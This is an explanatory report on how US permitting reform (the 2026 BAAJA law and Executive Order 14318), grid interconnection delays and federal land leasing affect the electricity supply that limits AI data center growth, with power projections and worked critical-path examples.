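# How government action on permits and electricity changes what limits AI scaling

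## Why electricity limits AI growth and what a government can change

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. Besides the chips and the building, it needs cooling equipment and a large, steady supply of electricity. Since 2025 the United States and China have both tried to speed up the supply of electricity. The US government has issued federal orders, changed grid rules and supported nuclear power. On 3 December 2026 it also enacted a permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). In China, the state directs the construction of power plants and power lines. How much these measures add to AI growth depends on which input arrives last, because a data center can't run until it has all of them.

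### What a data center needs

In training, a model learns from data, and in inference, the trained model answers users' requests. Both run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Training a recent frontier model (one of the largest and most capable of its time) takes about 10^26 calculations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026). Companies spread that work over hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

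Operators pack the chips into fridge-sized racks, which give off intense heat. In a modern site, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates in the racks, picks up the heat and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Cooling, networking and the other parts of the servers also use electricity, so GPUs account for only about 40% of a site's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

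Because of this overhead, people measure data center size in two ways. IT power is what the computing hardware can draw. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses, and it is what power companies have to plan for. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else when it lacks better evidence about a site. A site with one gigawatt (GW) of IT power therefore needs 1.2 to 1.4 GW of facility power. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Epoch AI equates it with the use of about a million US homes.

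The supply also has to be steady, especially during training. Power companies distinguish firm service, which they guarantee at all hours, from non-firm service, which they can cut when the grid is short of power. Developers have mostly wanted firm service.

### How much power AI draws now, and how much by 2030

The largest training runs drew 100 to 150 MW each in 2025, according to an estimate in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by Epoch AI and the US electricity industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster that drew 22 MW.

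EPRI projected the growth from three trends. The computation in the largest runs had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Hardware does more with each watt every year, by an assumed 33 to 52%. Developers can also let a run last longer, which spreads the same work over more days and lowers the peak draw, and EPRI assumed that durations would grow 10 to 20% a year. They cannot stretch much further, because a run of more than 14 or 15 months loses to one that starts later on better chips. With middle values for the last two trends, the yearly growth in power is

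4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6.

EPRI projected that a single training run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, based on growth of 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year from about 100 MW in early 2025. The projection did not account for limits on power supply. EPRI thought the top of the range less likely and doubted that a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030.

Sites big enough for the low end of the 2028 projection already exist. As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates the IT power of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus at about 1,037 MW, Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Epoch bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80% of the time they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A company may also divide a site among many jobs, so a campus's total power is only the most that one run there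 could use.

Epoch AI found that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Another year and a half at that pace would raise the record from New Carlisle's level to about 3.6 GW by the spring of 2028. The largest project on Epoch's list for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW. Epoch lists a planned site only once construction has begun, so later projects may close part of the gap, but the projects listed so far are growing more slowly than the trend.

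Totals for the whole industry are less certain. EPRI assumed 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide for 2025, half of it in the United States. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that running every AI chip sold through 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied each chip's maximum rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to account for everything around the chips. Part of the gap between the two figures is probably due to a year of very fast growth, and part to the difference in method. OpenAI, for example, used 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

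Forecasters also differ in what they count. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimated annual energy use from shipments of servers and chips. All US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Smith and colleagues expect 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. AI servers make up 55% of the 2030 figure, excluding their cooling. In *Powering Intelligence*, EPRI's 2026 update of its scenarios, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues started instead from construction sites and announced plans, and estimated 9 to 17% of US electricity.

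| Forecast | What it counts | Recent level | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | US AI data centers, power capacity | 5 GW (2025) | over 50 GW |
| Ostrovsky | US AI data centers, if the trend continues | a large share of the tens of GW in use worldwide (mid-2026) | up to 100 GW |
| Blanford and colleagues | all US data centers, IT capacity | 35–44 GW (2024) | 56–132 GW |
| Smith and colleagues | all US data centers, grid connections | about 44 GW (2024) | 148 GW |

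The last row shows how much the estimate depends on definitions. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 GW. Smith and colleagues double this to 148 GW because backup requirements and maintenance mean data centers use only about half of the connection capacity they request. If operators used three quarters of it, the same computing would need about 99 GW of connections. Neither figure is a forecast of what will be built. Smith and colleagues did not model shortages of grid power, and Blanford and colleagues warn against treating announced capacity as a forecast of peak demand.

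### Why one large site is harder to power than several

Training is the smaller part of this load. Smith and colleagues assume that it used about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will use about 20% in 2030, with inference using the rest. But developers prefer to train a large model in one place, while inference can run in many. The chips in a training run exchange results at regular intervals, so a delay in one part of the cluster delays the whole run, as IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) explained in 2024.

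A training run at a single site gets all its electricity through one set of lines and substations, usually from one local utility. xAI's first Colossus cluster in Memphis drew about 150 MW, or 5% of the local utility's peak demand. A 1 GW site there would have drawn a third. Ostrovsky considers a 10 GW run possible by the end of the decade if trends hold. That is more power than the largest plant in the United States can generate, which is about 7 GW.

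Ten 1 GW sites can each draw on a different substation and, if they are far enough apart, on different utilities and power plants. Google has reportedly linked training clusters 15 to 50 miles apart, and in October 2025 researchers at Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. They still expected developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first, because distance slows the exchange of results and requires a lot of new fiber-optic cable. Splitting the load also doesn't reduce the total power needed, so two campuses 20 miles apart may have separate substations but still compete for the same scarce power plants.

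### Why speed to power became the developers' main worry

Developers use the term "speed to power" for the time between choosing a site and receiving the electricity it needs. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, that wait had reached as much as seven years by 2025, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Construction is rarely the slow part, since the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

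Much of the wait is for interconnection, which is the study, upgrades and contract that a power plant or a large load needs to connect to the grid. A large load is a single customer, such as an AI data center, whose demand is big enough to need its own grid study. US utilities had little recent experience with growth on this scale because national electricity use had barely risen since 2007.

The US also had little generating capacity to spare. The rated capacity of its power plants grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2024, to 1,318 GW. CSIS adjusted these figures for how much planners can count on each type of plant at peak demand, using factors from PJM. PJM is the largest US regional grid operator and runs the grid and power market across several states. It credits nuclear plants with 95% of their rated output, coal with 84%, gas with 78%, onshore wind with 34% and solar with 13%. By this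 measure, which CSIS calls rough, national capacity has stayed flat since 2010 and may have fallen. CSIS concluded that every new gigawatt of data center demand needs a matching gigawatt of dependable capacity in the same planning region.

Some developers have bypassed the queue by putting power plants at the data center, with or without a grid connection. This is called on-site or behind-the-meter generation. In Memphis, xAI rented trailer-mounted gas generators. They cost far more per unit of electricity than a large grid-connected plant, but energy is a small expense compared with chips, and xAI had a 140 MW data center running in 122 days.

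CSIS called electricity the binding constraint on US computing, meaning the input whose shortage currently limits growth. Suppose a hypothetical country has enough chips for 20 GW of data centers, buildings for 15 GW and electricity for 12 GW. It can run only 12 GW, and more chips or buildings would not change that. CSIS reported in 2025 that the largest cloud companies were in about this position, with more chips than they could power. Researchers at Epoch AI argued in December of that year that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Even if each chip does 40% more computing per watt every year, the electricity that new chips require still grows about 1.8-fold a year.

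### The slowest step sets the date

The same reasoning applies to a single project's schedule. Suppose a developer needs a permit, a grid connection, a gas turbine and chips. The utility will connect the site only if the developer adds new generation, so the project needs both the connection and the turbine. The developer starts work on all four on the same day. The durations are illustrative.

| Step | Months | Months it could slip without delaying the project |
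|---|---|---|
| Permit | 24 | 24 |
| Grid connection | 48 | 0 |
| Turbine | 42 | 6 |
| Chips | 12 | 36 |

The data center starts when the last step finishes:

start date = max(24, 48, 42, 12) = 48 months.

The developer waits for all four at once, so the project starts when the longest wait ends, at month 48, rather than after the 126-month sum. If a government halves the permit time to 12 months, the project saves no time, because the grid connection still takes 48. If the government instead halves the connection time to 24 months, the project starts at month 42, when the turbine arrives, which is only 6 months sooner. To start at month 24, the developer needs both a faster connection and a faster turbine. To start any earlier, it would also need a faster permit.

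The critical path is the chain of steps that determines a project's finish date, and shortening any other step saves no time. In the example the chain is a single step, but it is often longer because some steps cannot begin until others end. If no lender will pay for the turbine before the permit arrives, those two steps take 24 + 42 = 66 months in sequence and determine the finish date. Halving the permit time then saves a year, while halving the grid connection time saves nothing. The same reform can therefore save a year at one site and nothing at another, depending on which steps must wait for others.

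A developer who can run entirely on the turbine doesn't need a grid connection and starts at month 42. But on-site generation leaves the project exposed to delays at turbine factories, where waits have grown long.

### What a government can change

A government has six main levers on these steps.

- Legal approval. Before major federal actions, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US agencies to study the environmental effects. Congress and the agencies can shorten these studies or exempt whole classes of projects, which speeds up the permit step.
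- Access to land. A government can lease its own land to developers, which saves the search for a site and sometimes a round of local approval. The site still needs power.
- Grid rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets in the United States. Its rules affect how long a connection study takes, who pays for upgrades, and whether a data center can connect sooner by accepting non-firm service.
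- Money. Loans, tax credits and purchase contracts can make a power plant or a factory worth building. They do less for a developer who already has the money and is waiting for a delivery.
- Direct construction. A state that controls its power companies can order plants and lines before any customer asks for them, as China does.
- Trade policy. Tariffs change the price of imported grid equipment, and export controls decide which countries can buy the best chips.

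Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips for years, so the two countries may be short of different things. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, by Epoch AI's count from customs records. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If China is short of chips, another gigawatt of power would add less computing there than in Virginia, where data centers are waiting for electricity.

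## Faster environmental review and federal permits

A developer can often build a data center on private land without federal approval. Federal review begins when an agency must make a decision about a project, such as whether to issue a permit, lease land or lend money. If that decision counts as a major federal action, NEPA requires an environmental study first.

NEPA requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects but does not dictate what they decide. An agency can find that a pipeline will damage a river, publish the finding and approve the pipeline anyway. The main burden on a developer is therefore delay, first from the study and then from any lawsuit over whether the study was good enough.

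### Three levels of study

The agency first checks whether the project fits a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that normally have no significant effect and need no full study. If none fits, it usually writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study to determine whether the effects will be significant. If the agency finds they won't be, it publishes that finding and the review ends. Otherwise, it must prepare an environmental impact statement, with a draft, a round of public comment and a final version.

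Only a small share of federal decisions need an impact statement, but large energy projects often do. Impact statements took 4.5 years on average, a quarter took more than six years and 9.5% took more than ten, according to *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that backed the law with some reservations. The figures come from a study R Street published in 2021. In 2023 Congress limited impact statements to two years and assessments to one, though agencies can extend these limits, so the average for a new project is probably lower now.

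Moving a project to a lower level of environmental review saves far more time than speeding up the work within a level. For example, a pipeline upgrade that qualifies for a categorical exclusion doesn't need an impact statement. Much of the recent reform works this way, by adding exclusions or taking decisions out of NEPA.

### The other permits

Other federal laws add steps, and two of them can stop a project. Under the Clean Water Act, a developer who wants to fill protected wetlands or streams needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. For work with small effects, the Corps has nationwide permits, which approve a type of activity in advance. Larger fills need an individual permit, which is a federal action and so triggers NEPA. The state must also certify that the project will meet its water quality standards.

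The Endangered Species Act requires an agency to consult federal wildlife officials if its decision may affect a protected species, and bars it from approving a project that would threaten the species' survival. The National Historic Preservation Act requires agencies to consider damage to historic places and to consult Native American tribes about sites that matter to them. Like NEPA, it requires agencies to follow a procedure but does not forbid the damage.

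Agencies can do much of this work at the same time, so a faster impact statement saves nothing if the wildlife consultation takes longer.

### What lawsuits add

After an agency approves a project, opponents can sue, arguing that the environmental study was inadequate. Until December 2026 they sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. That act sets no deadline, so they had six years, the limit that 28 U.S.C. § 2401(a) sets for most civil suits against the federal government. If a court found a serious flaw, it could cancel the approval, and the developer then had to stop while the agency redid the study.

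*BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), an article from the energy trade site Joule Post, cites a study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, of solar and wind projects that had completed a full environmental impact statement. Opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects. The challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the rest.

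If lawsuits caused that whole 15-month gap, they added an average of about 5 months per solar project and 7 or 8 months per wind project in the group. The real effect could be smaller, because opponents tend to sue over contentious projects that might have run late anyway. It could also be larger, because agencies write longer studies when they expect to defend them in court, which slows even projects that nobody challenges.

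The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors faster permitting, reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. The sample includes only disputes that reached an appeals court, so the average overstates the delay from a typical lawsuit and better indicates the delay a developer risks if a suit goes to appeal.

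The Supreme Court had already made such suits harder to win. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), opponents of a railway that would carry oil argued that the agency should have studied the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The Court held that it did not have to, and told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and quality of their studies. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026), a lawyer's memo against the bill, observed that courts had become far more reluctant to cancel permits over a weak NEPA study, since the agency would probably reach the same decision again. Part of the delay in the older figures was therefore likely to shrink even without a new law.

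### Executive Order 14318

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), on 23 July 2025 to speed up federal permits for AI data centers and the equipment they depend on. The order defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work. It also covers projects that supply data centers, including power lines, gas pipelines, substations, turbines, nuclear equipment and chip factories.

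A project in either group qualifies for faster treatment if it meets any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 MW of electric load;
- it protects national security;
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Every data center that fits the definition automatically passes the load test. The $500 million test matters mainly for suppliers, since a pipeline or power line can cost that much without using much electricity. The thresholds exclude almost no frontier AI sites. The New Carlisle campus, for example, has about ten times the required load.

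The order tries to let more federal decisions on qualifying projects go ahead without a full NEPA study. It gave agencies 10 days to list existing categorical exclusions that could help. It then directed the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to work with them on new ones, but set no deadline for that work.

The order also limits when federal money triggers NEPA. The statute already exempts loans and grants if the agency has no substantial control over how the recipient uses them. The order adds a presumption that an agency lacks such control when federal aid covers less than 50% of a project's cost. If an agency lends $900 million toward a $2 billion power plant, the loan covers 45% of the cost, so the agency can presume that NEPA does not apply to it. If the loan were $1.1 billion, or 55%, the agency would have to examine how much control it had. The presumption applies only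 to the funding, so if the same plant needs an individual wetlands permit, that permit can still trigger a review.

The order also uses FAST-41, a program Congress created in 2015 to coordinate permits for large projects. A federal council runs it and publishes each project's schedule on a public website, the Permitting Dashboard. When an agency reports a qualifying project, the council's director may list it there within 30 days as a "transparency project". The director is then supposed to help eligible projects become "covered projects", which have full status in the program. FAST-41 lets developers and agencies see which permit is holding up the others and shows the public when an agency misses its dates, but it doesn't remove any legal requirements.

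The order gave the Army 180 days, until January 2026, to review whether data center work needs its own nationwide water permit. It also called for a single endangered species consultation covering ten years of common construction activities, instead of a separate one for each project. That consultation starts only after the Interior and Energy departments have identified sites, so it does little for a developer who already has private land. The Environmental Protection Agency was to revise its rules to speed permits on both federal and private land.

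The order doesn't estimate how much time it would save. Developers can't enforce it in court, because its last section states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government, so an agency that ignores a target faces pressure only from the White House. A later president can also revoke it, as this order revoked President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure. Binding deadlines and new limits on lawsuits needed an act of Congress.

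### How Congress passed BAAJA

The House acted first, passing the SPEED Act (the Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act) by 221 to 196 on 18 December 2025. The bill told courts to defer to agencies, as the Supreme Court had done, and gave opponents 150 days to sue. A court that found a violation could only send the study back, and the approval would stay in force during a 180-day repair period, according to Mondaq's *SPEED Act Passes House*. A late amendment denied the bill's protections to offshore wind projects, which the Trump administration might delay or cancel, and several Democrats objected to it, according to *Federal Permitting* in the construction trade publication ENR.

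On 30 September 2026 the Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and the Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced BAAJA, a much broader bill that kept the 150-day limit. The Senate passed it 62–33 on 19 November. The House accepted the Senate's text without changes by 249–176 on 1 December, as Joule Post reported. The president signed it two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

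Most analyses of BAAJA describe the September bill, S. 5653, which did not become law. In November the sponsors replaced it with a long substitute, which they attached to an unrelated tax bill, H.R. 2347. The House voted on that version, listed in House Rules Committee's *Senate amendment to H.R. 2347* (2026). Democrats on the Senate's energy (ENR) and environment (EPW) committees listed the changes in their *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*. The substitute kept the main structure but softened several of the provisions that critics had attacked most.

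### What BAAJA changes in the review itself

BAAJA lengthens the list of decisions that do not count as major federal actions and adds categorical exclusions. Examples include some gas pipeline work, geothermal tests and infrastructure repairs that cost less than $10 million, according to a congressional analysis summarized in *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026). Each comes with conditions. R Street Institute names two exclusions that bear directly on electricity supply, one for putting better wires on existing power lines and one for expanding the capacity of gas pipelines within land corridors they already occupy.

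The bill also changed how an agency chooses the level of study. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the September text, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), an agency may combine two or more exclusions to cover one project, but not if the exclusions overlap and depend on size, acreage or cost. This limit should stop a developer from stacking exclusions meant for small projects to cover a large one. An agency may also skip its own study if a state, a tribe or another federal process has produced an equivalent one. Other agencies must accept the level of study the lead agency chooses. The substitute added that agencies may reuse the analysis from a similar project.

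The September bill set a deadline for each step toward the final study and the permit, and the applicant could enforce these deadlines in court. According to Bookbinder, if an agency missed a deadline, senior career officials involved in the review would have to spend at least half their working week fixing the delay, and the head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the agency finished. Bookbinder doubted that these penalties were constitutional. The sponsors kept the travel limit in the substitute and made clear that it can apply to the head of the Army Corps.

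The substitute also appears to set a one-year deadline for federal decisions on projects that need neither an assessment nor an impact statement. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group that opposed the bill, warned that the wording could apply well beyond energy, for example to communications licenses and workplace safety approvals. The deadline would help energy developers because a categorical exclusion ends the NEPA study but doesn't make the agency issue the permit.

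For the other permits, Joule Post lists these changes:

- Nationwide Clean Water Act permits last 10 years instead of five.
- A state needs clear and convincing evidence to refuse a water quality certification, and must decide within nine months for certain gas and power line projects.
- Endangered species consultations have shorter timelines, tied to the NEPA deadlines.

Tying the consultations to NEPA addresses the delays that parallel steps can cause, because a fast impact statement helps only if the wildlife consultation is done by then too.

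Agencies have 180 days, until 1 June 2027, to rewrite their procedures. If an agency starts an impact statement that month and meets the two-year limit, it finishes in June 2029, which leaves 18 months to build a project meant to run by the end of 2030. A large new pipeline or power line will be hard to build in that time. An upgrade that qualifies for an exclusion could start about two years sooner.

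### What BAAJA changes in court

The litigation rules took effect when the president signed the law.

| | Before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a NEPA study | six years in most cases | 150 days |
| Who can sue | anyone the decision harms, over an issue that anyone raised in public comments | only those who raised the issue themselves and allege direct harm |
| Where the case starts | usually a district court | a federal appeals court |
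| If the study is flawed | the court could cancel the approval | the court returns the study to the agency, and the approval stands |
| Halting work during the case | possible | not for a NEPA violation alone |

The comment requirement applies only to projects whose comment period falls after the signing. According to ENR and EPW Democrats, cases about gas and electricity projects under the two main federal energy laws go to the appeals court in Washington, D.C., and most other cases go to the appeals court for the project's region.

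Joule Post calls the cut in the deadline to sue, from six years to 150 days, the sharpest change in the law, but it probably saves less time than it appears to. Even Bookbinder, who opposed the bill, thought 150 days was enough, because opponents who have followed a review try to sue quickly anyway. FAST-41 had also already cut the deadline to two years for the projects it covers. Lenders benefit most from the shorter deadline, because they learn within five months whether anyone will sue.

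The rule on flawed studies has a larger effect. Under the old law, a developer who lost in court could face years of extra delay. Now the developer can keep building while the agency repairs the study, so an opponent who wins on NEPA alone can get the study improved but can't delay the project. Starting in an appeals court also removes a round of litigation, since many cases used to go through a district court first. Courts can still halt work over violations of other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, although Bookbinder noted that opponents must now show a "substantial likelihood" of winning.

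In the previous section's example, a lender refused to pay for a turbine until the permit arrived, and the project took 66 months. A more cautious lender might also wait until the deadline to sue has passed. With a 150-day window for lawsuits, the project would take 66 + 5 = 71 months. With a six-year window it would take 138 months, so in practice lenders had to accept the risk or not lend. If the new rule on flawed studies convinces the lender that the approval will survive a lawsuit, the lender doesn't need to wait the extra five months.

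### Protecting permits after they are issued

An agency can also withdraw a permit after granting it, and NEPA does not address when it may do so. As the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains, a developer who lost a permit could ask a court to decide whether the agency had acted arbitrarily. That can take years, during which a half-built wind farm earns nothing. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), which supported the bill, treats political abuse of permits as a threat to every kind of infrastructure.

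Section 1401 of BAAJA bars agencies from revoking or altering federal permits except in listed circumstances, such as responding to a court decision or preventing harm that is immediate, specific and substantial. In the substitute, a project gets this protection only once it has all the federal permits it needs to build or operate, so agencies could still revoke or alter the permits of a developer that has four of the five it needs. Section 1402 lets developers sue if the government treats their type of project worse than others. A wind developer could, for example, compare current permits with the pattern of the past ten years. To win extra damages, the developer must prove bad faith.

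The strength of the protection will depend on the courts. The substitute allows agencies to act against a permit "pursuant to any applicable law or regulation", and provides that nothing in the section limits their authority under other laws. A broad reading of those words would undo most of the guarantee. Earthjustice expects judges to reject that reading, but only after extensive litigation. Lenders can't rely much on section 1401 until the courts settle the question.

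This part of the law makes a project less likely to lose an approval after its developer has spent money on construction, but it doesn't speed up approvals. That protection should matter most to wind and solar developers while the administration is hostile to them, and to gas developers if a later administration is hostile to gas.

### The environmental groups' case and the sponsors' reply

The law divided groups that usually agree. Unions and the clean energy industry supported it, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026).

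Opponents objected most to what they called "forever permits". Earthjustice argued that if new evidence shows a plant raises cancer risks over decades, the harm may not be "immediate" enough for an agency to change the permit. Bookbinder argued that an agency has little reason to study a project carefully if it knows a court can't stop it, so the reviews that remain may become a formality. Faster reviews also leave residents less time to organize. Earthjustice also raised concerns about tribal consultation, because it thought the new definitions and shorter timelines would let officials decide more often that historic preservation rules do not apply.

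Scholars of environmental and energy law sent senators a list of twelve objections on 13 November, in *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026). They disputed the claim that the bill helps the climate. Even the most favorable modeling, they wrote, has a worst case in which emissions stay roughly the same. The modeling assumes that liquefied natural gas exports will be 8 to 15% higher but doesn't count the resulting emissions, and it projects pipeline construction up to 34% above recent levels. They also complained that the Senate had held no hearing on the bill.

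Supporters replied that the old rules were blocking clean energy too. Heather O'Neill, who heads the clean energy association Advanced Energy United, said slow and uncertain regulation had kept such projects off the grid, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Resources for the Future's figures support her, at least for large projects, since opponents sued over half of the wind farms in that study. Supporters also said that the main environmental protections remain in place, and Senator Whitehouse noted that a separate part of the law makes data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. A White House official, Jarrod Agen, said the law would unlock $1.5 trillion in energy investment. That would be true only if permits were what held back all of those projects, and many are also waiting for a grid connection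 or equipment.

The sponsors made some concessions. They added harm to human health and the environment to the reasons for changing a permit, and they required courts to approve settlements with developers. They kept the rule that a project can continue while an agency repairs a flawed study. Both sides agree that this rule saves developers time by taking away opponents' power to delay, but they disagree about whether that is good.

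### How much of this reaches a data center

Faster federal reviews and permits may not help most data centers, which stand on private land and need few federal permits. Federal review seldom seems to delay the buildings, since developers finish the largest AI sites in less than half the time an average environmental impact statement has taken.

The power supply is another matter, because parts of it depend on federal decisions.

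| Part of the project | Usual federal decision | Triggers NEPA? |
|---|---|---|
| Data center on private land | often none; a permit if it fills protected wetlands | only with an individual permit or enough federal money |
| Gas turbines at the site | an air permit, often from the state | no |
| Gas pipeline between states | approval from FERC | yes |
| Wind or solar farm on private land | often none | rarely |
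| Power line across federal land | a right-of-way | yes |
| Nuclear reactor | a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | yes |

The objection therefore holds for the data center itself, but not for some of the infrastructure that supplies it. The executive order's definition of a supplier project includes pipelines, power lines and power plants, and the opponents' own figures show a large increase in pipeline construction as one of the law's effects. A shorter review could save a year or more for a developer in Virginia who needs a new gas pipeline to run on-site turbines, but it would not help one who is waiting for the utility to upgrade a local substation.

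Even when a power plant needs federal review, the data center may not get all the time saved. In the study by Resources for the Future, a solar plant takes 38 months without a lawsuit and 53 with one. Suppose a data center needs both that plant and a grid connection that takes 48 months, and all three start on the same day. Avoiding the lawsuit would finish the plant 15 months sooner, but the data center would have both the plant and the connection only 5 months sooner.

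With a lawsuit: max(53, 48) = 53 months.

Without one: max(38, 48) = 48 months.

Preventing the lawsuit brings the solar plant forward by 15 months and the data center by 5 months. If the grid connection took 54 months, the data center would gain nothing. Waits that long are common. At the end of 2024, about 2,290 GW of power plants and batteries were seeking a grid connection in the United States, and the median project completed between 2018 and 2024 took about 4.5 years from connection request to operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in Joule Post.

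Permit reform should therefore most help projects that already have equipment and a grid connection, or that need neither, such as a pipeline upgrade. It also matters more if the data center is on federal land, because the lease is a federal decision and can bring the whole site under NEPA.

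## Building data centers on federal land

The US government owns more than a quarter of the country's land, including nuclear sites, military bases and much of the West. Since January 2025, two presidents have ordered agencies to offer some of this land to AI developers. A lease shortens a developer's wait for electricity only if the site already has spare power.

### What federal land offers and what it adds

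A developer building on federal land deals with one landlord, while assembling a large private site may mean buying from many owners, any of whom can hold out for a higher price. The Energy Department picked its sites for their available land, grid access and security, according to Converge Digest's *US Dept of Energy Picks 4 Federal Sites for AI Data Centers*. One is Paducah, a closed uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky. Enrichment used enormous amounts of electricity, so the plant has transmission lines that a new campus can use.

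Officials also wanted to overcome growing local opposition to data centers, according to *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Local zoning rules generally don't apply to the federal government's own use of its land. Private tenants have less protection because some state laws still apply to them. At Paducah, for example, Kentucky's utility regulator must approve the campus's power contract.

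In return, the developer faces federal decisions that it might avoid on private land. A lease can trigger a NEPA review of the whole campus, and the agency usually runs a competition before it negotiates one. Tenants don't get federal money. At Idaho National Laboratory, they must pay to design, build, run and eventually dismantle their projects, and they owe rent, mainly in cash, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

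### From Executive Order 14141 to section 9

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It required the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites by the end of February. Developers were to start construction by the beginning of 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. They also had to secure enough new clean power to match their data centers' needs. Nuclear, geothermal, wind and solar plants counted as clean, as did fossil fuel plants that captured their carbon.

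President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, but he kept the idea of leasing federal land. Section 9 of the new order directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites to developers after consulting industry and the Commerce Department. The Defense Department is to lease land on military bases competitively when its secretary finds this "necessary or desirable", and the projects must support the military's energy, workforce or mission needs.

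Section 9 has no deadlines, no minimum number of sites and no clean-power condition. Dropping that condition let developers plan to use gas plants without carbon capture. They still have to obtain turbines, so the change gave them more options but doesn't guarantee earlier power.

### The Energy Department's four sites

In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites and aimed to start operations by the end of 2027. It narrowed the list to four in July and said it could choose partners by the end of the year, according to its announcement, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*. It did not choose a developer for any of the four until July 2026.

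| Site | Developer | Data center | Power plan | Latest status | First power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | none announced | no size announced | none announced | sought proposals in September 2025 | no date |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | none | no size announced | none announced | turned proposals down for now, August 2026 | no date |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | lease still to be signed, August 2026 | no date; construction ends in 2031 |
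| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | 2 GW on site, gas first and nuclear later | negotiating a lease since July 2026 | no date |

Idaho had the most land and was the first to seek proposals. The department planned to choose developers by 19 December 2025 and had identified nearly 44,000 acres for possible leasing, according to RadWaste & Materials Monitor, a trade newsletter. *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, put the total at up to 100,000 acres. Nearly a year after the planned date, the department does not appear to have announced a choice.

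At Oak Ridge, the department offered two parcels of 95 and 150 acres and received proposals before its deadline of 1 December 2025. In August 2026 a spokesman said the department was turning them down for now so it could concentrate on completing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, a closed enrichment plant in Ohio where it had announced a similar project in March (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge -- for now*). It gave no other reason. Oak Ridge had land and interested developers, so the limit may have been how many complicated leases the department could handle at once.

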